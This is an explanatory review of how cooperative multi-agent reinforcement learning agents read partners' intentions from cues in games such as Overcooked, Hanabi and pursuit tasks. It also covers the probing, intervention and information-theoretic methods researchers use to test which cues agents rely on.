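# How learned agents read partners' intentions from incidental cues during coordination

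## What does it mean for an agent to read a partner's intentions from a cue?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a task together. Training makes the actions that preceded a good result more likely. An agent's best action usually depends on what another agent, its partner, is about to do. The partner often cannot announce its plan, so the agent has to rely on what it can observe, such as where the partner stands, which way it faces, what it carries and when it moves. A cue is any observable feature that helps predict the partner's next action.

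Saying that an agent reads a cue means that its behaviour varies with the cue in a way that fits what the partner then does. This doesn't establish whether the agent has anything like an idea of what its partner wants, which researchers need other methods to investigate.

Agents often do very well with the partners they trained with and badly with anyone else. They may have learned to depend on cues that are reliable only for their training partners. Other explanations are possible, and we need some vocabulary to tell them apart.

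### Two cooks, one kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that has since become a standard test. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At every time step, each cook moves one square, stands still, or "interacts" with the tile it is facing, for example by taking an onion from a dispenser or dropping one into a pot. Three onions fill a pot, the soup cooks for 20 time steps, and a cook then has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work. If both try to step onto the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024), so misjudging a partner's route can waste a time step.

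In the original game, each cook can see everything in the room, including where the partner is, which way it is facing and what it is holding. But the cook can't see the partner's policy, the rule the partner uses to choose its actions. The cooks also can't send messages, so they can signal only by moving and by leaving things on counters.

Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in this kitchen when a person is standing near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the AI cook faces a pot that still lacks onions. Given the layout of the room, the quickest plan is for the person to add the onion and the AI cook to serve the soup. But the person's position strongly suggests that they are about to pick up a dish. An AI cook that expects optimal play misreads this cue. It assumes the person will turn round for an onion and heads for its own dish dispenser, so both cooks end up fetching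 dishes for the same soup.

### What training produces

A policy in this field is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each available action. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write it as π(a | τ), the probability of action a given the agent's history τ of observations, actions and rewards. Training searches for policies that maximize expected total reward. In a fully cooperative task the agents share that reward, and Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that a shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it and which got in the way. For example, in a cooking game, a cook that spends the round in a corner gets the same 20 points as the cook that served the soup.

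Under partial observation, an agent sees only part of the task's state. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) makes the kitchen partially observable. Each cook sees only the squares within a set distance, and the indicator showing which of several recipes is current may be visible to only one of the two cooks.

What an agent can learn from a cue also depends on whether it has memory. A feed-forward network responds only to the present observation, while a recurrent network carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Gessler and colleagues used a feed-forward network in the fully visible kitchen and added a recurrent layer for the new one. A cook without memory cannot notice that its current partner has gone left five times in a row. It can still act on the partner's habit of going left if it trained with that partner throughout, because its weights, which are fixed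 after training, already reflect the habit. So an agent may be well adapted to its partner without having learned anything about that partner during the game.

### Grounded information, incidental cues and conventions

A cook can infer some things about a partner from the rules alone. A partner holding an onion can put it into a pot that has room, but can't pick up a dish until it has put the onion down. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) calls this grounded information, meaning what one can deduce from the rules of the task without assuming anything about what a policy intends by its behaviour. It holds for any partner, including one that acts at random. It is also rather weak, because it seldom determines which of the possible actions the partner will take next.

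An incidental cue is more informative but generalizes poorly to other partners. Suppose one cook always turns left before fetching a plate. Nothing in the rules ties left turns to plates, but a partner whose policy has learned the pattern can start on the onions a step early. With a different cook, the same turn may predict nothing or the opposite.

Trained agents have habits that could serve as cues to their intentions. Carroll and colleagues observed that agents trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot in one kitchen. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction for a given part of the task. In the smallest kitchen, they kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was blocking it. People noticed this last habit and stayed out of the way. Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative. The observations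 also concern people reading agents, so separate evidence is needed on whether agents read each other's habits.

A convention is one of several equally good ways to act or signal, and it works only if both partners use it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which keeps cars from colliding even though no driver knows where the others are going. In the kitchen, an onion on the middle counter might mean "make recipe A". Gessler and colleagues saw something similar in OvercookedV2, where agents put an ingredient on the middle counter to pass on the recipe. Once partners share such a code, they can also learn from the lack of a signal, so if there are only two recipes, an empty counter means recipe B.

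A convention is useful only if a partner responds to it, which is not true of a habit. A cook that turns left out of habit gains nothing from being understood, and would turn left even if its partner ignored it. But a cook that puts an onion on the middle counter as a signal wastes steps unless its partner responds.

A single observation can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, a cook may stand facing the top pot with an onion in hand. The "interact" action works only on the tile a cook faces, so the rules alone make this the only pot it can fill on the next step. The cook may have chosen the top pot over an equally good bottom one out of habit. If the pair has come to use the top pot for recipe A, the choice is a message. This overlap complicates the study of facing direction, which trained agents do use, because showing that an agent responds to it does not show whether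 the agent is responding to the rules, the habit or the message.

### Hanabi and the particle worlds

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. There are 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 upwards, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives, and under the published rules a team that loses all three scores nothing.

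Bard and colleagues calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and up to four from finished stacks. That is too few to tell the players the colour and rank of every card they need to play, so good teams have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. They can do this because everyone sees every action and can ask why a player chose it.

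The line between grounded information and convention is hard to draw here. Suppose a player learns that one of their cards is red. The colour is grounded information. The player may then reason that a teammate would probably not have used a token to hint at a useless card, and so play the red card. By the strict definition, this inference isn't grounded, because it rests on an assumption about the teammate's reasons. Yet it's hardly an arbitrary code, since Bard and colleagues note that beginners reason this way in their first game. By contrast, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a paper on training agents to play from grounded information, gives the example of a pair for whom a red hint means "play the second card", whatever that card's colour. A sensible stranger could make the beginners' inference but could not guess this code.

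Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, compute the exact probability that a play will fail, given the hints received and the cards in view, and attribute any success beyond that prediction to convention. The method is clean, but it seems to count both the beginners' inference and the secret code as convention.

The border between by-product and signal can also move during training. *Off-Belief Learning* trains its agents in levels, and agents at the first level play from grounded information alone. Even so, they choose hints in a regular order, which depends on the odds that the partner will hold a playable card. The next level's model of the game includes this regularity, so agents at that level learn to use it as a signal, and conventions develop from there.

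The particle worlds in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) are simpler. Round agents move among landmarks in a flat space. In the cooperative navigation task, the agents must together cover all the landmarks, and they lose points for collisions. Each agent sees the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but not where the others are heading, which they can show only by moving. In the cooperative communication task, a speaker sees the colour of the target landmark and emits a symbol, while a listener sees the landmarks and the symbol but doesn't know the target. The symbols start out meaningless, so the pair has to settle on a convention.

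The source of the uncertainty therefore varies by task. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) stresses the contrast between Hanabi, where the rules hide a fixed set of facts but the partner's actions stay visible, and a kitchen with a limited view, where the partner can walk out of sight and the agent can no longer see the cues.

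### Old partners and strangers

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play means pairing agents that trained separately. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two players each pick one of ten identical levers and score a point if they pick the same one. A pair that trains together settles on a lever and scores every time. Players from different pairs match one time in ten on average, because each pair settled on its lever independently. The self-play to cross-play gap is the number of points lost when a stranger replaces the training partner, and it shows that coordination got worse without identifying the cause.

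Two research programmes study coordination with strangers, and people often confuse them. In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues describe it, several designers build agents independently and cannot consult each other about the strategies that result. The problem is to find a training method they should all adopt so that their agents work together the first time they meet. Each agent's partner is then a stranger, but one trained with a method designed for meeting strangers.

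*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes ad hoc teamwork as the design of a single agent that joins unfamiliar teammates. The agent shares an objective with them but can't coordinate with them beforehand or control how they behave. One example is a drop-in football match, where the teammates may be good or bad and may have been playing together for years.

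Researchers also distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in different ways. Hu and colleagues say that ad hoc teamwork usually involves learning about teammates during the interaction, whereas pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time to update the policy. *CooT* (2025) makes the same distinction. The boundary is blurry because a recurrent network can change its behaviour mid-game while its weights stay fixed, and Gessler and colleagues' zero-shot tests include some kitchens where strangers can succeed only by working out a code as they play. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term to unfamiliar partners in general. A claim that a method "works zero-shot" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing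 who the partners were.

### What counts as an intention

In ordinary speech, an intention is a state of mind. Bard and colleagues use the word that way when they write about people, who explain one another's actions by beliefs and aims. Experiments on trained agents use a stand-in for intention that a computer can score.

Studies use different stand-ins for an agent's intention. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooperative navigation task and defines an agent's intention as the landmark it covers at the last time step. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* uses a short sequence of upcoming moves. For example, right, right, up may suggest that a cook is taking its ingredient to the top-left pot. Yang and colleagues train their agent to predict the partner's actions over the next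 few steps, its tendencies over a longer stretch, and its location.

These choices are sensible, but each leaves something out. The landmark where an agent ends up may not be the one it was heading for earlier, if another agent got there first. One can also get a sequence of moves right without knowing the purpose behind it. Matiisen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could be criticized as falling far short of reading intentions, but defend it as a building block for reading more complex ones.

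A network may also predict correctly without reading the partner's intentions. If a partner always uses the top pot, the network can predict that choice every time without taking in anything the partner does. Or it may copy one conspicuous feature of the input. Yang and colleagues guarded against this copying in the part of their agent that estimates the partner's state. They regarded the orientation channel as a direct shortcut, so they masked it in that part's input, and the estimate had to come from the rest of what the agent had seen.

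## How can researchers tell which signals an agent relies on?

If researchers mask an input to part of a network before training, as Yang and colleagues did with the orientation channel, that part cannot use it. Finding out what a trained network uses is harder. Suppose a cook tends to fetch a dish when its partner faces the left pot. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the partner's facing direction from the activations inside the cook's network. They can record many games and calculate how closely the cook's actions vary with that direction. Or they can change the direction in the cook's observations and see whether it still fetches the dish.

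A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, and a correlation in recorded games shows that the direction and the action occur together. Only changing the input, which is an intervention, shows that the direction affects what the cook does.

Most of these methods come from work on image and language models. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability research on agents trained together "anecdotal", so there are few direct tests of which cues such agents use.

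### Reading a network's activations

When a network processes an observation, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe predicts a chosen fact from that list:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. The agent's own weights stay fixed.

A probe can succeed on information that the policy ignores. For example, suppose the last layer of a cook's network contains two numbers, u and v. The first, u, is 1 when the partner faces left and 0 otherwise. The second, v, is 1 when the pot needs an onion and 0 otherwise. The cook fetches an onion if 0·u + 1·v is above 0.5, and a dish if it isn't. A probe can use u to predict perfectly whether the partner faces left. But u has a weight of zero, so the cook would do the same thing whichever way the partner faced.

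Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that networks can carry leftovers of this kind from earlier processing. Belinkov (2021) says in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed a network uses whatever a probe can find in it.

A probe may also succeed by using a correlated fact. If the partner faces left whenever the pot needs an onion, a probe could predict the direction from v alone, even if no number in the network represents the direction. A flexible enough probe can also learn almost anything, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. If a probe predicts the partner's target correctly 90% of the time, but a similar probe learns random labels with 85% accuracy, the first result is only weak evidence that the network represents the target.

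### Signals that partners ignore

A signal between agents can also carry information that the receiver doesn't use. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's signals carry information about what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which the signals change what the receiver does.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that agents could send informative signals without acting on the ones they received. In their simplest game, two agents each had two actions, and each agent's payoff depended on both agents' choices. The researchers redrew the payoffs at random every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged symbols that did not affect them, and then acted at the same time.

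After training, an agent's symbol helped predict its own next action, with a score of 0.202 on a scale where zero means no relation. The researchers then trained new agents, replacing every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original symbols could no longer affect the other agent, yet the score was 0.198.

The link came from the network's design. The same layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of symbol. Those layers learned to group situations by the action each one called for, so the symbols came to reflect the same grouping. When each agent had a separate network for symbols, the score fell to 0.028.

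Changing the symbol had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of these games. A probe could predict the other agent's action from the payoffs about as well without the symbol as with it, which suggests that the symbol added little information. A partner's habits in a kitchen could be redundant in the same way. Even if a left turn perfectly predicts a trip to the plates, a cook that can already see the finished soup doesn't need the turn to predict it.

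### Changing the signal

Researchers can test whether an agent relies on a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the score drops. Replacing the signal with another value that could plausibly occur in the same situation is safer than deleting it because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. If an agent has never seen a partner without a facing direction, deleting the direction may disrupt its play even if it never used the information.

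In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) applied this idea to a simulated driver approaching a traffic light behind another car. They scrambled the colour of the light during training, so the driver learned to copy the car ahead. This worked as long as the other car obeyed the light. When they set the light to red and had the other car drive on, the simulated driver ran the light too.

A failure like this could also mean that the altered situation is too hard. To rule that out, the researchers ran a comparison policy that could see the light but had trained without access to the other car's action, and it stopped. Because they had built the flaw in deliberately, the experiment shows that the test can detect a known dependence on another agent's behaviour, but not how often such dependence arises in ordinary training.

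Researchers can also change what the partner does. *MAGIC* (2026), a training method for cooperating agents, swaps one agent's action in simulation and compares what its teammates do over the next several steps. Looking several steps ahead matters because an action may change a teammate's later route without changing its next move. But the swap changes the world as well as the cue. If a partner puts the last onion in the pot, the soup starts to cook, and the agent may be responding to the soup rather than to the cue. To isolate the cue, researchers have to change it in the agent's observation and keep everything else in the kitchen the same.

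Other interventions act inside the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing a property from the activations and measuring the change in behaviour. If w is the direction along which a linear probe reads the property, the edited activations are

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-number example, w points along u. The edit sets u to zero and leaves v unchanged, and the cook behaves as before. In activation patching, researchers instead copy the relevant part of the activations from a moment when the partner faces left into a moment when it faces right. If the cook then acts as though the partner faced left, the copied part contains information that the policy uses.

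Both methods can mislead. An edit can leave some of the information behind or damage related information, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes both problems in earlier studies. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour after an edit doesn't prove that a network ignores a property, because the network may store the same information in a second place. Some networks compute named quantities, such as a partner's position, and researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by overwriting these directly.

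### Measuring dependence in recorded games

Researchers can compute information measures from recordings alone, whereas interventions require access to the agent and a way to rerun the game. The basic measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.

Plain mutual information can miss a signal that an agent relies on completely. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent whose partner always announces its next action truthfully. The agent chooses the best reply, which depends on that round's payoffs. Over many rounds with random payoffs, each announcement is followed by each reply equally often, so the mutual information between them is zero.

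The remedy is to compare cases in which the situation is the same. Conditional mutual information measures how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) p(y | z) ) ]

For each situation z, the fraction compares how often x and y occur together to how often they would if they were independent. The total is zero when they are independent in every situation.

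*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to examine how trained agents coordinate. In the formulas below, A is an agent's action, O its present observation, and H its earlier observations and actions. The subscript p marks the partner's equivalents.

| Measure | Formula | What it should detect |
|---|---|---|
| Private information flow | I(Hₚ, Oₚ; A \| H, O) | The partner's information helps to predict the agent's action, beyond what the agent itself has seen |
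| Same-moment action coupling | I(Aₚ; A \| Oₚ, O) | The two actions go together, beyond what both present observations explain |
| Directed action information | I(Hₚ; A \| H), averaged over the time steps | The partner's past helps to predict the agent's action, beyond the agent's own past |

The researchers divide each result by the uncertainty that remained about the agent's action, so that it falls between 0 and 1.

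In one example of same-moment coupling, two cooks with memory stand between two pots, and each can go left or right. Their present observations are the same every time, but they remember who went where earlier and usually split up.

| Cook 1 | Cook 2 | Actual frequency | Frequency if independent | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.132 |
| Left | Right | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.271 |
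| Right | Left | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.271 |
| Right | Right | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.132 |

Each row contributes its actual frequency times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that frequency to the one expected under independence. The second row contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25). The contributions sum to 0.278 bits. Each cook goes left half the time, so there was one bit of uncertainty to explain, and the normalized coupling is about 0.28.

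Directed action information can attribute to one agent information that comes from both agents' moves combined, as *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) shows. Suppose a partner in a kitchen moves at random, and a cook goes left if its own last move differed from the partner's and right if the two matched. The cook's next move can be predicted from both last moves together, but not from either alone. The cook does depend on its partner here, but the conditional measure assigns the whole bit to the partner, as if the partner's move were the only source.

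### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues applied their measures to 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. These included the particle worlds, Hanabi, both versions of Overcooked, a set of combat games called SMAX, and MaBrax, in which several agents control parts of one simulated robot. The researchers trained agents with and without memory, using two standard algorithms for every benchmark except the original Overcooked, where they used only one. They repeated each training run from 10 random starting points, or seeds.

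Information measures tend to come out above zero on limited data even when the variables are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measures. They used a fairly lenient test, counting a property as present if the real value exceeded the average shuffled value for at least one agent in at least one training set-up.

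| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory improved returns | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
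| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory improved returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios and in none of the kitchens, where agents can adapt to their training partners through their weights alone.

The researchers also measured how much an agent's past helps predict its action when its present observation is already known. The measure exceeded the shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, and they conclude that every policy depends on history to some extent, even where memory has no benefit.

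The comparison of returns is solid, but the claim about history is doubtful. The true value of the history measure is zero for a cook without memory, yet the estimates for memoryless cooks in the original Overcooked ranged from 0.10 to 0.17. In four of the five kitchens, these estimates were higher than those for cooks with memory.

This is probably because the same observation seldom recurs exactly, so the estimate is based on comparisons between similar ones. The past helps distinguish these similar observations, which appears in the estimate as dependence on the past. Shuffling doesn't correct for this because it also breaks the link between an agent's own observations and its actions.

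Private information flow has the same weakness. Each agent chooses its action from its own observations and memory. Once those are fixed, information that only the partner has can't affect the choice, so the exact value is zero for any agents that act separately. The rise from 1 of 5 kitchens in Overcooked to 9 of 11 in OvercookedV2 is consistent with the newer game's restricted view, so the measure may reflect a real difference between the games. But it can't show that an agent used something it had no way to observe.

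Directed action information can truly be above zero even when an agent is reacting only to the kitchen, because the measure leaves out the agent's present observation. For example, when a partner fills the pot with an onion, the agent sees the full pot and fetches a dish, as it might have done if the onion had arrived by itself. The 11 positive results in OvercookedV2 are therefore consistent with agents either reading their partners or reacting to the state of the kitchen. The comparison with 2 of 5 in the original game is also uneven, because the newer kitchens had twice as many training set-ups in which to produce a positive result.

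### Do coupled actions reveal rigid conventions?

All five original kitchens showed same-moment coupling, but only two showed influence over time. Tessera and colleagues interpret this as a sign of rigid conventions about where each cook goes. If they are right, researchers could use the measure to identify agents that are likely to fail with a stranger, without having to pair them with one.

The measure doesn't support that reading. The researchers say that coupling can't distinguish a sensible division of labour from an arbitrary convention. A perfectly rigid convention can even produce zero coupling. If one cook always goes left and the other always goes right, neither action is uncertain, so neither can reveal anything about the other. The audit also found no coupling in Hanabi, a game known for its conventions, because its players take turns and so make no simultaneous choices to couple.

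The effects in the kitchens are also tiny. Normalized coupling in the original Overcooked was 0.01 or 0.02. In the example with two pots, a value of 0.01 would mean that the cooks split up about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cooks without memory scored at least as high as cooks with it. When memoryless cooks choose separately, their true coupling is zero once both observations are fixed, so values of this size can arise without coordination.

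Cooks in these kitchens may still follow rigid conventions, such as the one-way traffic that Carroll and colleagues saw in the ring-shaped kitchen. Researchers could test for this by forcing one cook to go the other way and seeing whether its partner adapts, or by pairing cooks from separate training runs.

Tessera and colleagues acknowledge several of their study's limits. Their measures capture statistical dependence, not causation, although they use the phrase "genuine causal influence" in their rule for directed action information. The results describe the policies that two algorithms produced, and agents trained with other algorithms might coordinate differently in the same games. The measures also do not test how well agents perform with new partners.

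The study's one intervention added random noise to everything the agents observed in two particle-world tasks. Returns fell more in cooperative navigation than in a task where agents can tell each other their goals. This fits the statistical result, since the agents' actions had varied more closely with their observations in cooperative navigation. But the noise affected observations of both landmarks and partners, so the intervention can't show which the agents were relying on.

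## Which cues do trained agents turn out to use?

The most direct evidence so far on which cues trained agents use comes from a network that lets researchers overwrite one fact about the partner at a time. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues) introduced this network, and Grupen's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), gives the full account.

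### Overwriting one fact at a time

The network is a concept bottleneck. Its first part turns the observation o into estimates of a fixed list of facts, called concepts. Its second part chooses an action a from those estimates alone:

ĉ = f(o),  a ~ π(a | ĉ)

In the cooking game used for the main experiment, the list includes where each cook is, which way it faces, and whether it is holding a tomato, a dish or a soup. It also covers the pot and the loose tomatoes and dishes. Training minimizes

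L = L_RL + λ L_C

where L_RL falls as the cooks learn to earn more reward, and L_C measures the error in the estimates against true values from the simulator. The number λ sets how much accuracy counts. Accurate estimates earn no reward, so a cook has no incentive to steer towards situations that are easy to describe. With λ at 0.5 or below, these cooks scored about as well as cooks with ordinary networks.

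After training, Grupen could replace one of a cook's estimates, such as its teammate's position, with a fixed value and measure how much the team's score fell.

The game was Collaborative Cooking, an Overcooked-like game about making tomato soup, from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent test games. Each cook saw its own position and direction and an image of the 5 × 5 squares around it. The kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so two cooks could succeed by dividing the work or by ignoring each other, and training produced both kinds of pair. In one pair, one cook carried tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. In another, each cook made soup on its own side. When Grupen overwrote everything the cooks estimated about their teammates, the first pair's score collapsed and the second pair's held up.

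Grupen then overwrote the facts about the teammate, one at a time, in the cooks that had learned to coordinate. The score dropped only when Grupen overwrote the teammate's facing direction. Overwriting the teammate's position or what it was carrying had no comparable effect.

The kitchen's layout may explain this. The tomato carrier mostly faced south to take tomatoes from the bottom counter or east to put them in the pot. Its direction therefore showed which half of the job it was doing, and the other cook could probably use that to time its own trips. If so, direction was at least partly an incidental cue. The rules tie a cook's direction to the tile it can use next, but a partner that filled a pot from the other side would face west, and a cook that had learned to watch for "east" would not notice the pot being filled.

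### How far to trust the result

The fixed value may have lowered the score only because the network had never encountered it. To check this, Grupen recorded how each cook's network represented the direction its teammate faced most often, and inserted that representation throughout the game. Grupen also tried representations that indicated the other three directions with equal confidence. The score fell in every case, so an unfamiliar value can't be the whole explanation. A familiar direction may still produce an unfamiliar combination, such as a teammate that stands at the pot but apparently faces the tomatoes.

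Leakage is harder to rule out. The estimate of direction is a set of scores, one for each compass point, and training could have packed other useful information into small variations in those scores. Overwriting the scores would then destroy that information too. Grupen tested for this by replacing every estimate with the true direction, which should hurt the performance of agents that rely on the extra information. Performance fell only slightly, but the agents in this test came from Clean Up, a different Melting Pot game. Leakage deserves a closer look in the kitchen because the cook's view is narrow. The network as Grupen describes it has no memory, so once a teammate is more than two squares away, it has to estimate the teammate's direction from something else the cook can see.

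Facing direction also mattered in two-against-two Capture the Flag. Grupen examined the red team when it first began to win during training. Overwriting any player's direction in the attacker's network lowered the team's score. For the defender, only its own direction and one opponent's mattered. These agents were responding to opponents as well as to a partner. The analysis compared players' directions and flag positions, so it doesn't show whether direction mattered more than the players' positions.

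### Taking the cue away

Grupen also trained new cooks whose list of concepts did not include facing direction. Again, one fact about the teammate stood out, this time whether the teammate held soup.

Hiding a suspicious cue may not make an agent less dependent on its training partner, because several features of a partner usually vary together and training can settle on another of them. Soup was presumably informative in the first experiment too, but the cooks there did not need it. An overwriting test identifies the cues that a particular trained network uses, which may be only a few of the cues that would have worked.

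Testing cues one at a time can also miss some that a network uses. Suppose a cook fetches a dish if its teammate is facing the pot or standing beside it, and the two usually occur together. Overwriting the network's estimate of either cue would change little, because the other would still trigger the same action. Detecting this would require overwriting cues in pairs. Grupen's test of all the teammate facts at once would show that the cook depends on some of them, but not which ones.

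The soup might even be a better cue than direction. It gives some grounded information, since a teammate with full hands can't pick up a dish, and that should still hold with a new partner. Grupen sees reliance on a single signal as a sign of brittle, specialized conventions and one reason trained agents fail with new partners. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't include new partners. Pairing both sets of cooks with cooks from other training runs would show whether switching from direction to soup made them better or worse at working with new partners.

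### Positions in a chase

In a chase, position is an obvious candidate for a cue, though it made little difference in the kitchen. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) trained three pursuers to catch one evader on a surface whose edges wrap round, so there are no corners to trap it in. Each pursuer sees every agent's position and heading, then picks its own heading. A capture earns 50 points, and every step without one subtracts 0.1. The evader follows a fixed rule that sends it towards the widest gap between pursuers, giving more weight to nearer pursuers. Pursuers slower than the evader can't outrun it, so they have to close the gaps together.

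Slow pursuers that start from scratch almost never catch anything, and so have nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore began training with pursuers 1.2 times as fast as the evader and lowered the ratio in stages to 0.4. They also started the pursuers off with experience of chasing the evader directly. They compared the resulting team with three others:

| Team | What each pursuer responds to | Capture as the pursuers get slower | Angle of attack at capture |
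|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, scripted | The evader only | Drops off at equal speed | Spread evenly |
| Trained without sight of teammates | Itself and the evader | Fails at 0.8 of the evader's speed | Nearly the same for each pursuer every time |
| Pincer, scripted | The evader and its teammates' positions | Fails at 0.8 | Spread evenly |
| Trained with a full view | Anything in view | Still succeeds at 0.5 | A preferred angle, with adjustments |

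The pursuers that couldn't see their teammates learned fixed roles, such as one always coming from the left. This stopped working when they became too slow. The full-view team also had preferred angles of approach, but it varied them.

To measure how much the pursuers influenced one another, Grupen and colleagues calculated the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action at the next step:

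I(aᵢᵗ ; aⱼᵗ⁺¹)

The researchers call this influence position-based because an action changes a pursuer's position, which its teammates then see. The full-view team's influence reached an average of 0.375 bits per step and rose as the pursuers got slower. No comparison team exceeded 0.15 bits. At low speeds, almost 30% of the full-view team's steps had above-average influence for that chase, compared with 10% to 15% for the other teams.

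These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the influence score also rose slightly at the lowest speeds for the greedy pursuers, which ignore one another. The researchers call this "phantom coordination". They found that pursuers running straight at the evader sometimes happened to form a triangle around it, in one case for 60 steps.

The formula allows such errors because it leaves out the evader. Suppose the evader is on the left in half of the chases and on the right in the other half, and two greedy pursuers always run towards it. The first pursuer's move then perfectly predicts the second's next move, so the formula gives one bit of "influence" even though the pursuers never look at each other. Once the evader's position is known, the first pursuer's move adds no information about the second's, so the measure conditioned on that position is zero.

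The measure also seems to understate how much some agents respond to their teammates. Agents on the pincer team are programmed to adjust to their teammates' positions at every step, yet the team scored no higher than 0.15 bits.

The capture results are better evidence. The two teams were trained the same way, except that pursuers in only one team could see each other, and that team kept catching the evader at much lower speeds. So information about teammates evidently helped. But these pursuers saw both the headings and positions of their teammates, and either could explain the advantage. The two teams had also learned different strategies by the end of training. Hiding teammates from the sighted team after training, or shifting only their apparent positions, would have tested its reliance on the cue more directly.

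### When the partner is out of sight

The full-view pursuers could always see one another. Yang and colleagues worked mainly with a burrito kitchen in which each cook sees only a 7 × 7 window centred on itself. Its partner repeatedly leaves that window, and the cook then has to rely on what it saw earlier.

Their agent keeps two running summaries of the past. One draws on the full observation and chooses the actions. The other, the belief state, draws on the same observation with the orientation channel masked, and it learns only to predict the partner. It makes three kinds of prediction:

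- The first concerns the partner's next nine actions, with each counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the partner is about to go right, right and then up, those moves have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81.
- The second covers the partner's actions from the tenth step onwards, which is meant to capture its general tendencies.
- The third gives the partner's rough location, to within a 2 × 2 block of squares, now and up to 20 steps ahead.

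The simulator provides the right answers during training. In play, the agent has only its own observations.

The agent converts the belief state and a measure of its uncertainty about the partner's location into a message, a set of numbers that it adds to the summary it uses to choose actions. To test the message, Yang and colleagues set it to zero and left the observation and the agent's memory unchanged. They then compared the action probabilities with and without the message, according to how long the partner had been out of view.

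The message made little difference while the partner was visible. Its effect grew after the partner left the window and shrank again after a long absence, when old observations are little help in locating anyone. This pattern also counts against the possibility that zeroing the message merely disrupts the network, since that disruption should appear while the partner is visible too.

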